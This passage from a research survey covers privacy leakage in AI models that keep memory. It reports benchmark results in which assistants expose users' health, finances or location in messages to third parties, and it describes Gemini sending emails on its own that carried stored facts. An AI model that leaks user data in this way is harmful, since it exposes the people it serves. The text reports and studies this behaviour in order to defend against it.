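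After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. Some of the guesses would have been right from base rates alone, so the gap is more informative than the totals. The gap appeared for all four models and widened when a stronger model read the same summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without.

Users had less to explain to an assistant that remembered them, so they wrote fewer words, and at first the summaries revealed less. With Qwen3.8-27B, this lasted for about half the run, so a short experiment could have given the opposite result.

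### From a hint to a stated fact

To find the source of the difference, Kaneko and colleagues counted the user messages that stated an attribute's value, such as "I'm a nurse", rather than giving a range or a cue.

| Share of user messages that give a value | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| First session, when memory is empty | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening message of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
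| Later messages in those sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

Before the assistant's first reply, users disclosed information about themselves about equally often whether or not the assistant had memory. After that, users whose assistant had memory did so about 50% more often than the others. In 38.1% of its replies, the assistant with memory mentioned a detail that could only have come from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28% of these mentions, corrected 5%, declined to discuss 1%, and did not comment on the remaining 66%.

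Memory mainly led users to specify attributes they had already hinted at, rather than to reveal new ones. Users gave the value of a hinted attribute for the first time in 1.5 of every 100 messages with memory and 0.7 without. For attributes they hadn't hinted at, the figures were 0.6 and 0.5.

A further experiment tested whether each disclosure made later ones more likely. The researchers continued the simulations from session 40 for ten more sessions, while another model edited the assistant's replies to remove every mention of some attributes, chosen at random for each user. They left mentions of other attributes in place for comparison.

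They first measured the immediate effect by editing single replies and generating the user's next message. Per 1,000 mentions removed, users gave the value of an attribute for the first time in about 5.1 fewer cases. The editing removed about 1.8 mentions per attribute over the ten sessions. If each mention affected only the next message, the expected reduction per 1,000 attributes would be:

1.8 × 5.1 ≈ 9.2

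First disclosures fell by 21 per 1,000 attributes, from 58 to 37, which is about 2.3 times the predicted reduction. Part of the excess could come from effects later in the same conversation, which the prediction leaves out. But the ratio was 1.6 over the first five sessions and 2.3 over all ten, as one would expect if disclosures accumulate in memory and prompt further mentions.

### Why correcting or refusing doesn't end it

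A user who sees a wrong guess can correct it, but the correction usually reveals the truth. If the assistant assumes that a user owns their home, a user who replies "I rent, actually" fixes the mistake by disclosing their housing status.

To study users who wanted to avoid this, Kaneko and colleagues ran a version in which software blocked any message that stated or confirmed an attribute and made the simulated user write another. These users corrected only 3% of the wrong values that the assistant brought back from earlier sessions, while unrestricted users corrected 31%. At the next test, the guesser repeated 52% of the wrong values for restricted users and 33% for unrestricted users. Wrong values appeared in only 3% to 4% of replies, but they tended to stay in the record.

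Refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal the answer. Among the restricted users, those without health insurance refused to discuss it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for those with insurance. By Bayes' theorem, a refusal therefore triples the odds that the user is uninsured.

After users refused, the guesser more often took them for uninsured. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users and fell from 90% to 71% for insured users. The same pattern appeared for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income, so refusing tended to expose people who had something to hide and cause others to be mislabeled.

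These figures depend on Claude's idea of what a person would rather not discuss, and real people may refuse for other reasons. The simulated users also couldn't delete memories or start a temporary chat, which most commercial assistants allow. It is hard to leave the loop by choosing one's words carefully, but users who notice it can still leave through the settings.

### Eight people

The researchers also ran a small pilot with eight people, who each used an assistant for matters in their own lives over 30 sessions. Memory was on for five sessions, then off for five, and so on, and participants didn't know when it changed. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. After every session, software tried to infer these attributes.

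By the end, the software had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Across all participants, 31 attributes first became inferable in a session with memory on and seven in a session with memory off, and the difference was in the same direction for every participant. Seven of the eight participants had at least one correctly inferred attribute that they didn't remember stating.

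People also reacted much as the simulated users had. They left 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected and confirmed 11% of them when memory was on, although they had agreed not to reveal the attributes. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect in the general public, but their results make it unlikely that the effect came entirely from how Claude played the simulated users.

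### Where to break the loop

Kaneko and colleagues used the two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash, to compare remedies that act at different points in the loop. The simplest was an instruction to the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. Another remedy anonymized the user's messages, and a third anonymized the saved summaries. The researchers also tested two idealized filters, one that blocked user messages stating an attribute and one that also blocked messages hinting at one.

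| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Replies that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Anonymized summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Anonymized user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Filter on statements | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
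| Filter on statements and hints | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |

Helpfulness measures how well a reply serves the current request, and coherence measures how well it carries forward what the user said earlier. The instruction worked best overall because it removed the extra leakage and kept most of what memory had added to the answers. The other remedies lost much more of the gain in coherence. The strictest filter leaked least, but its answers were no better than those of an assistant without memory. No provider could run it, because it needs the user's true attributes to detect the hints.

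The instruction works partly because it separates preferences from attributes. The assistant can use what the user asked for, tried or liked in earlier sessions, so it can keep suggesting lentil recipes without remarking on the user's religion. Jiang and colleagues, who marked down remarks such as "I know you like X" as creepy, would probably also favour such replies.

At 53% leakage, the summaries still revealed about half of the attributes. The instruction stops the assistant from drawing out more, but doesn't limit what users volunteer. It was also less effective in one test with a stronger reader. When Kimi K3 read the summaries from Qwen3.8-27B, the instruction lowered leakage from 62% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance, while having no memory lowered it to 53%.

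The loop also appeared with two other kinds of memory. Mem0, which updates and deletes individual facts, raised leakage by ten points for both models. Retrieving only the five most relevant summaries, which left the assistant with less of the history to mention, raised leakage by six points for Qwen and three for DeepSeek.

### Facts in messages to other people

Many people ask assistants to write messages to someone else, such as a landlord, a bank or a colleague. The recipient sees only the message, so the harm depends on how much of its memory the assistant includes.

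*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses contextual integrity to test what an assistant exposes from its memory. It has ten fictional people, each with about 147 attributes, and 49 tasks, such as applying for a loan or arranging a medical examination. One of them, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension. His doctor needs to know this when he books an examination, but his financial adviser doesn't need it to plan his investments.

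The researchers put all of a person's attributes into the context window and asked a model to write the message. They counted an attribute as violated if the model ever revealed it in a task where it didn't belong. They also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts the model included, because a model that reveals nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers generated five messages for each task, the figure rose to 25.1%. A user would normally send only one of the five, so 9.6% is closer to what 40 real messages would expose, and no single recipient would see all of it. But repeating a request sometimes produced a leak that the first attempt had avoided, so a message without a leak is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

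Some of the leaks had no plausible purpose. One message to a university's financial aid office included a change in the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Another, to the human resources department, included a divorce case number, and a third, to an emergency room, included a withheld $3,500 bonus.

More often, the model picked the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to the financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. Leaks also became more common as the researchers added irrelevant facts to memory, while completeness stayed the same. A user who has talked to an assistant for years could therefore face a higher risk than a new user.

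Across eight models, the share of attributes leaked over five messages per task ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also included the smallest share of the necessary facts, at 44%. But leaking more did not always make a message more useful. Qwen-3 32B leaked almost three times as many attributes as GPT-5, yet included 58% of the necessary facts to GPT-5's 57%. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced its leaks but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed.

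The main weakness of this test is that GPT-5 labelled which facts belonged in which message. The researchers prompted it to answer as people with three different attitudes to privacy, and used a label only when all the answers agreed. GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested, so it may have had an advantage from being scored against its own labels. The scoring was also lenient because a fact counted as revealed only if the message stated it in full.

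### What people consider too much

For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), 599 people compared messages written by AI and marked the ones that gave away sensitive information. Guided by these judgments, two language models then scored newer models on 200 scenarios. Instructions that stressed privacy reduced leaks from 23.3% to 14.5% of scenarios for GPT-5.5, and from 34.1% to 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, they also made Claude Opus 4.7 leave out needed information more often, in 16.5% of scenarios instead of 10.8%.

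The rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers checked that their scenarios made leading models leak. In one scenario, a charity worker asks for an email requesting a $12,500 grant and tells the assistant to get the budget figures from a banking app. GPT-5.5 gives the budget but also writes that the charity has $5,423.15 in its checking account. In another, the user wants to give only a general reason for a colleague's absence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro writes that he is in a safehouse under police protection.

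Both facts came from connected software that the assistant had consulted for the task. An assistant that reads email and files can therefore leak information that the user never typed and may not know the assistant has found.

The annotators often disagreed about details, so even a very careful assistant could not satisfy everyone. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 on whether a message leaked something and only 0.12 on whether it left out something necessary.

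### The refrigerator at the hotel

A message can reveal a health condition without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a recipient could work out a sensitive attribute from an assistant's reply to an ordinary request.

In the main example, a colleague invites Paula Phillips to a conference in Chicago and asks whether she needs anything from the hotel. The assistant's memory about Paula has 30 entries. Most are ordinary, such as a receipt for hiking socks, a vegetarian diet and a meeting on Friday. Three concern type 1 diabetes: a tax record, text messages to her mother and a note from a clinic.

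GPT-6.1 Sol writes a friendly reply that mentions the meeting and asks for vegetarian breakfasts, late checkout and "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". The reply doesn't include the word "diabetes", but another model, given only the reply, first guesses that the sender has diabetes.

The researchers then removed the three diabetes entries and had the assistant answer the same invitation. This time, the reader guessed only that Paula was vegetarian. This second run controls for what a reader would have guessed anyway, from chance or from the rest of the memory, and so deals with the base-rate objection that weakens some earlier research on attribute inference.

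The full test has 950 cases, which combine ten people, ten sensitive attributes and ten requests, leaving out implausible combinations such as a pregnant man. The attributes cover health, religion and money, and the requests mostly concern travel and meals. Huang and colleagues scored leaks only in cases where the assistant could do the job without acting on any restriction stated in the sensitive entries.

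For each case, the assistant wrote five replies with the sensitive entries and five without. The formula for leakage is:

leakage = average over cases of [max_i I(y_i) − max_i I(y°_i)], with i from 1 to 5

Here y_i is a reply written with the sensitive entries and y°_i is a control reply. I equals 1 if one of the reader's top three guesses names the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Because of the "max", one revealing reply out of five is enough. Paula's case scores 1 − 0 = 1. If the reader had also guessed diabetes from a control reply, it would have scored 1 − 1 = 0.

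| Model | Names the attribute | Names it, with privacy instruction | Reader infers it | Reader infers it, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

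The privacy instruction was to avoid oversharing and include only what the recipient needed. With it, the first three models almost never named the attribute, yet the reader still inferred it in 16% to 25% of cases, or 13% to 21% when allowed only one guess. The instruction reduced usefulness only slightly, since all five models still met the user's stated needs in at least 90% of cases.

These percentages count the worst of five replies, and the risk from one reply is lower. Leaving the control aside, if GPT-6.1 Sol were equally likely to leak in every reply, a rate of 25.2% over five replies would imply a rate per reply of:

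1 − (1 − 0.252)^(1/5) ≈ 5.6%

If the same cases leaked every time, the rate per reply would be the full 25.2%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because some combinations of attribute and request were much riskier than others. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to leak on the same combinations.

### How much is a hint?

A list of words determines whether a text counts as naming an attribute or hinting at it. For diabetes, the list contains "diabetes", "diabetic", "type 1" and "T1D", but not "insulin". Paula's reply therefore counts as inferential leakage, although most people would say it discloses her condition. Requests for a halal meal or a place to pray also count as hints.

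Other cues require more guesswork. A request for less salt can suggest high blood pressure, a request for an aisle seat and pasteurized food can suggest pregnancy, and a preference for a longer, cheaper ride can suggest a low income. The cues for Islam include asking for no pork in shared dishes and for food cooked without wine, similar to the requests in the dinner email. A longer word list would narrow the gap between the two kinds of leakage. The gap matters little to the user, since the recipient learns about the condition either way.

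Removing the attribute's name from memory didn't help either. Huang and colleagues deleted words such as "diabetes" from the records but kept details such as a list of medical supplies. With the privacy instruction, leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol was 25.3% for the edited records and 25.2% for the originals. Leakage was lower, at 17.8%, when memory held only plain statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes," probably because detailed records give the assistant more ideas for special requests. A provider that removes diagnoses from memory but keeps the related details may therefore do little to reduce leakage.

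Without the privacy instruction, more reasoning reduced direct disclosure but had much less effect on hints. GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.9% at its highest, while the share of cases in which the reader could infer it fell only from 45.8% to 39.8%. With the instruction, more reasoning brought no consistent improvement.

One objection is that a person with diabetes may need a refrigerator and might be annoyed if the assistant didn't ask for one. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why, which works because people want refrigerators for many reasons. The reason for requesting a kosher meal is much harder to hide. When a need can't be stated without revealing the attribute behind it, they recommend that the assistant explain the risk and ask the user before sending the message.

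They also treat every correct inference as a violation, regardless of what the recipient already knows. If Paula's colleague had shared a hotel with her before, the request might reveal nothing new. The assistant usually can't know this, which is another reason to ask.

A memory may leave traces in a model's output that are too faint for a person to notice. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the output can reveal that a particular memory, such as one about a pregnancy, was in the model's context, even when the task was unrelated.

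### A comedian writes to the landlord

Preferences can cause trouble in messages to others even when they reveal no sensitive attribute. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of ten fictional people, each with five preferences about how the assistant should write. One person might like a humorous tone, emojis and the nickname "Rambo". The models then wrote formal messages to recipients such as tax officials, lawyers and loan officers.

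Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each message. Bold type might help a tax official find the important figures, for example, but jokes would not. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which left 1,950 decisions. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applied.

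| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences almost as often when they were unsuitable as when they were suitable. Yoon and colleagues quote failures in which models explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, addressed a loan officer as "Financial Wizard", and signed a message to an insurance agent as Rambo.

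The models seem to have treated each stored preference as an order that applied everywhere. The preferences concerned how the assistant should write to the user, and the models didn't account for someone else reading the text. They hadn't lost or misread the preferences, since every model could list them correctly when asked.

A short instruction to apply only preferences that suited the task helped all four models a great deal. They still applied suitable preferences almost as often as before, in about 85% to 87% of cases. The instruction helped DeepSeek V3.2 much less than Gemini 3 Pro, so a provider would need to test it on its own model. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that part of the problem comes from the instructions that accompany the memory.

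Some preferences reveal personal information, such as a request for text that works with a screen reader. If an assistant mentions that preference in a job application, or formats the application to suit it, the employer may learn something the applicant had chosen not to disclose.

### Memory in products people use

Most of these tests gave a model an invented memory in a laboratory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026, using accounts for two fictional people. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. A user who checks the visible memory before asking an assistant to write to an employer could therefore miss some of the information the assistant might include.

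Attackers can also steal stored memory, as several studies cited by Kaneko and colleagues demonstrate. But an assistant can disclose stored information without an attack. Of the five assistants, only Gemini sent emails by itself during the experiments. In 31.9% of Jarin and colleagues' attempts with Gemini, the email gave an outside recipient a stored fact that nobody had mentioned in that session. They chose prompts that might provoke such leaks, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

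## What users expect, notice and accept

If users could foresee what an assistant might infer from a message, they could leave out the revealing detail or open a temporary chat. They could also correct or delete an inference if they saw it afterwards. Researchers have tested how well people foresee and block inferences, and have asked which inferences they mind.

### Reading a model's conclusions about oneself

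Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to upload their conversation histories to a tool that showed what a model could infer from them. The tool used up to 100 recent conversations per person and at most four of the user's messages from each. It inferred the user's identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals, and linked each inference to the messages it was based on.

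After browsing for about 15 minutes, participants picked one inference from each of the six categories. The tool then added the most sensitive unpicked inference from each category. Participants rated these 12 inferences from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, usefulness, surprise and comfort. One person had only 11, so there were 215 inferences in total.

Average comfort was 4.0, and participants reported far more interest than distress. One compared the tool to a journal. However, 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences they had not expected (average 1.74) than with those they had expected (3.17). One woman did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but she had not expected the system to infer this from her conversations.

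Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) found less favourable reactions in *AI Never Forgets*. Most of the 20 ChatGPT users they interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. These users were reacting to ChatGPT's real memory, while the other group saw conclusions that a research tool had just drawn. People willing to upload their histories to such a tool may also worry less about privacy than most.

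### False, unwanted or in the wrong hands

False inferences were the most likely to cause discomfort. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of them, or roughly 65%. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a lasting habit from a single request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports a similar fault in ChatGPT's own notes, which tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnoses.

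True inferences caused discomfort less often, in 15 of 166 cases (9%). One participant felt that an inference linking legal records to gender identity was "a little bit of a violation", given the political climate. Another did not want the system to reveal the subject of unpublished research. A filter for health, religion and similar topics would miss this. Participants also rated 23 true inferences, some of which may be among the 15, as not worth the system having. For example, one person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

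A true inference could also be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the platform. They had chosen to deal with the platform, but not with advertisers or outside tools. Participants were more comfortable with the platform using an inference if they thought it was useful for the system to know, but this made no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it.

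The questions paired each recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising. About half the participants also found the idea of outside tools acting for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

### The controls people asked for

Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences. Many were content for the platform to keep true ones as long as they could restrict who else used them. They wanted inferences tied to a single task to expire, and they wanted to approve any sharing with outside companies. The links to the original messages helped them decide by showing whether the tool had misread a message or invented the inference.

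Participants were less comfortable with the platform using inferences about relationships (3.11) than about interests (4.17), but ratings varied widely within each category, so a rule for each category would be too crude.

On average, the tool produced 411 inferences from 208 messages per person. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take more than an hour, and many users have written far more messages. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that standing rules save effort but ignore the circumstances that made participants accept one inference and reject another.

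### Predicting what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could spot the risk before sending a message. They had 240 American adults each read four short, artificially generated comments. Every comment was chosen because a model could infer one particular attribute from it. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth.

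Participants recognized the attribute that a comment revealed in 48% of cases. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. Only 8% of participants recognized all four attributes, and 14% recognized none. Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The researchers found no sign that frequent chatbot users did better.

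They also calculated a score that gave equal weight to recognizing the revealed attribute and ruling out the other seven:

score = ½ × (1 if recognized, otherwise 0) + ½ × (number correctly ruled out / 7)

The average was 0.58. This is only slightly better than the 0.5 that someone would get by rating every attribute "very unlikely" every time.

The participants knew that the comments might reveal something and were looking for it, which people seldom do when they make an ordinary request, such as asking for a recipe. But the comments were by invented strangers, and participants might be more alert to clues about themselves. Judging strangers' comments instead of their own probably also reduced their concern. After learning which attribute each comment revealed, 28% were not at all concerned about including any of the four comments in a chat, and 44% were at least slightly concerned about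 all four.

### Rewriting a message to hide a cue

Wang and colleagues then asked participants to rewrite each comment so that it kept its meaning but a model could no longer infer the attribute. When they ran the inference again, 28% of the rewrites had worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time.

They also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and either replaces it with a placeholder or makes it vaguer. It found something to change in 78% of the comments. In those comments, placeholders worked 24% of the time and vaguer wording worked 12% of the time. Rescriber looks for stated personal details rather than hints, so it was not suited to this task.

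In one comment, a taxi driver says that people "respected me driving them around more" after the driver turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which kept the clue about driving. ChatGPT removed the clue by writing about "interacting with them". The participant's version worked better for a ghost story set in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. The participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and the model could no longer infer Munich.

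The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Making details more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

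These success rates are higher than the overall 28% because the researchers aimed to include equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The comparison still suggests that paraphrasing is a poor choice, since it often repeats the clue in other words. The other strategies' success rates are too close to rank, especially since only about 14 rewrites added ambiguity.

Participants knew which attribute to hide, but real users would first have to notice the risk. If noticing and rewriting were unrelated skills, a user would manage both about 13% of the time (0.48 × 0.28). A successful rewrite also hides a clue in only one message. The user who asked for a meal plan around night shifts could disguise every clue to their job in that request and still reveal it by mentioning the ward a month later.

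### Agreeing to inferences that don't exist yet

One view is that users accepted these inferences when they signed up. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues said that help with emails was worth it and that they had "signed away that violation".

Such an agreement is informed only if the user has at least a rough idea of what the assistant may infer. But at sign-up the user has not written anything, and later inferences depend on what they go on to write, how the messages combine, and which model processes them. For example, someone who asks for a lentil curry recipe has no reason to think about religion, because inferring it becomes plausible only after later messages.

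The provider could not list the inferences in advance either, since the research tool drew about two from every message. A broad warning that the assistant "may infer personal characteristics" would cover them all but not help anyone decide what to type. Participants in *Beyond PII* could barely predict what a model would infer from a comment they had just read, so they could hardly predict what it would infer from messages they had not yet written.

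People also become less guarded over time. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions described sharing more as they grew comfortable, partly because the companion remembered them. Users may have been far more cautious when they accepted the terms than they are a year later. Many never read the terms. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that 13 of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support had never read a privacy policy.

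A defender of sign-up consent could reply that people often agree to things they can't list. A patient doesn't know everything a doctor may conclude from an examination, but can rely on the doctor to use the conclusions for treatment and keep them confidential. Open-ended consent is more reasonable when the limits on use are clear, even if the inferences are not. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues reasoned similarly. They mostly accepted that the platform would use inferences to help them, but did not regard each prompt as permission to make lasting claims about them or pass those claims on. Legal consent has further conditions.

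### What users gain from memory

The case for memory is that it helps people, that they can switch it off, and that many choose to keep it. As an example of the benefit, Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Some people whose chatbot has no memory also want it to have one. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two versions of a stress-management chatbot, one with a memory that drew on data from a wearable ring. Users found the version with memory more personal, and some users of the other version wished it could remember past conversations and find patterns in their stress. But the two groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about equally, and the version with memory sometimes told people they had slept badly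 when they had slept well.

The largest experiment found little benefit. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, one that used their answers to a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Participants discussed relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They noticed that the assistant with memory was more personalized, but did not rate it as more useful, competent or appropriate. They also did not find it creepier or feel more regret about sharing information.

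These results suggest that memory neither greatly improves answers nor disturbs most people. But five days is a short time, and people asking for relationship advice usually explain the situation anyway. Memory may help more with a long project or a complicated medical history.

The experiment also shows why researchers need to measure people's behavior as well as ask them about it. Participants gave similar ratings of how much they had disclosed whether or not the AI had memory. But when Akbulut and colleagues counted disclosures in the messages, the number rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. The result was exploratory, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. It fits the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, in which memory led users to reveal more, and suggests that people may not notice when they disclose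 more.

### What users choose

People say they care about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of American ChatGPT users, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), ChatGPT users said they weighed the benefits of memory against its risks and wanted more control over it.

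In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people did tasks with a chatbot whose profile menu led to settings for memory and model training. Nobody looked for the settings. When the researchers added a panel showing them beside the chat, eight people explored them and five used at least one. The group was small and the panel drew attention to privacy, but the change suggests that people had ignored the settings partly because the menu kept them out of sight.

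People who find a setting may still misunderstand it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), some participants thought "local-only processing", which keeps data on the user's device, controlled whether the AI could look up outside information. Others don't expect any precaution to work. Of the 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 11 took no precautions, and five of those 11 thought trying was pointless.

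Leaving memory on is weak evidence that someone wants it, especially in assistants that turn it on by default. Asking an assistant to remember something is better evidence. A keyword search by Dash and colleagues found such requests from 25 of their 80 participants, which suggests that some users want the feature, even though ChatGPT saved most of the notes without being asked.

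## Defences, and what they cost in personalization

An assistant with no memory can't expose what it remembers, but it can't adapt to the user either. Every other defence keeps some of the benefit of memory and some of the risk. If m is a policy, meaning a rule for what the assistant collects, stores and uses, the best policy is the one that maximizes

U(m) − λL(m)

Here U is what the user gains from personalization, compared with an assistant that knows nothing about them. L is leakage, meaning how much more accurately someone can guess the user's attributes than they could from base rates alone. λ (lambda) is the weight the user puts on privacy. This table compares three policies, using invented numbers:

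| Policy | U | L | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember everything | 10 | 30 | 7.0 | 1.0 | −20 |
| Remember only preferences | 8 | 12 | 6.8 | 4.4 | −4 |
| Remember nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ rises, the best choice moves from the first row to the second and then to the third. Some policies are never the best choice, whatever the value of λ. For example, if deleting memories at random gave a U of 5 and an L of 20, remembering only preferences would be better on both measures.

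The formula is hard to apply. The provider usually chooses the policy, while the user suffers most of the harm from a leak, so the two may want different values of λ. Researchers also measure leakage in different ways, and some of these measures don't test whether anyone can infer anything about the user.

### When a fact is worth its risk

How much removing a fact harms the answer depends on the task. An assistant needs a record of the user's gout to plan a suitable dinner, but not to translate a letter to the landlord.

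Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*. They took 384 requests that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the original and the edited request. A reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer, then scored both answers.

| Information removed | Kind of request | Change in score |
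|---|---|---|
| Social relationships | Carrying out a task | −14.25 |
| Health | Personal conversation | −5.78 |
| Social relationships | Personal conversation | −2.07 |
| Health | Analysis and reasoning | +0.12 |
| Health | Carrying out a task | +0.19 |
| Finances | Looking up information | +0.56 |

In the last three rows, the answers were no worse without the fact, so anyone who values privacy at all should leave it out. In the first row, privacy and usefulness conflict, because an assistant can hardly organize a family visit without knowing who is in the family. A fixed rule such as "always remove health information" would make the answer much worse in the second row but no worse in the fifth.

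The individual numbers are less certain than the overall pattern. The 1,920 statements fell into 42 combinations of information and request, an average of about 46 each, so a few unusual requests could change a score substantially. The scores also have no natural unit, so −14.25 is large only in comparison with the others.

Replacing a fact with an invented one sometimes worked better than removing it and sometimes much worse. When the assistant had a task to carry out, replacing a health condition with a false one led to scores about 14 points lower than removing it, because the model built its answer around the wrong illness. In personal conversations, replacement did slightly better than removal, by 1.64 points. The model can still infer from a made-up condition that it should reply sympathetically.

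The effect of removing a fact also depends on which other facts remain. Removing a health fact together with a related interest reduced personalization by about six points more than the combined effect of removing each separately, perhaps because the illness explained the interest. When facts overlap, removing only one makes little difference. Someone who deletes "I'm a student" but leaves in a complaint about exam revision loses little personalization and gains little privacy, because the complaint still suggests that they are a student.

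### Rewriting messages before they leave the device

Whom a defence can protect against depends on where it acts. If software changes a message before the user sends it, nobody else, including the provider, receives the original. A defence inside the provider's system can protect only against people who see the assistant's output.

Staab and colleagues, who had tested GPT-4 on Reddit profiles, later designed a method that runs two models in a loop. One acts as the attacker and guesses the writer's attributes from the text, and the other rewrites the text to remove whatever revealed them.

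For the user who wanted a meal plan around night shifts, the attacker might first guess that the user is a British nurse or doctor from the mention of revalidation, so the rewriter changes that to "some paperwork". In the next round, the attacker might still guess England or Wales from the supermarket's Sunday hours, so the rewriter changes the remark to "I need to shop early on Sunday". The night shifts have to stay because the meal plan depends on them, so the loop can't remove every cue to the user's job.

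Yan and colleagues built a version called TRACE, which gives the rewriter more guidance. The rewriter receives the attacker's step-by-step explanation of its guess and a list of the most influential words. To find these words, the software gives a small open model the text followed by a question about the attribute, then records how strongly each word influences the model just before it answers.

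They tested both versions on two collections of artificial comments, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. The table gives the share of attributes the attacker guessed correctly.

| Attacker and test set | No defence | Earlier loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Synthetic | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Synthetic | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, SynthPAI | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SynthPAI | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

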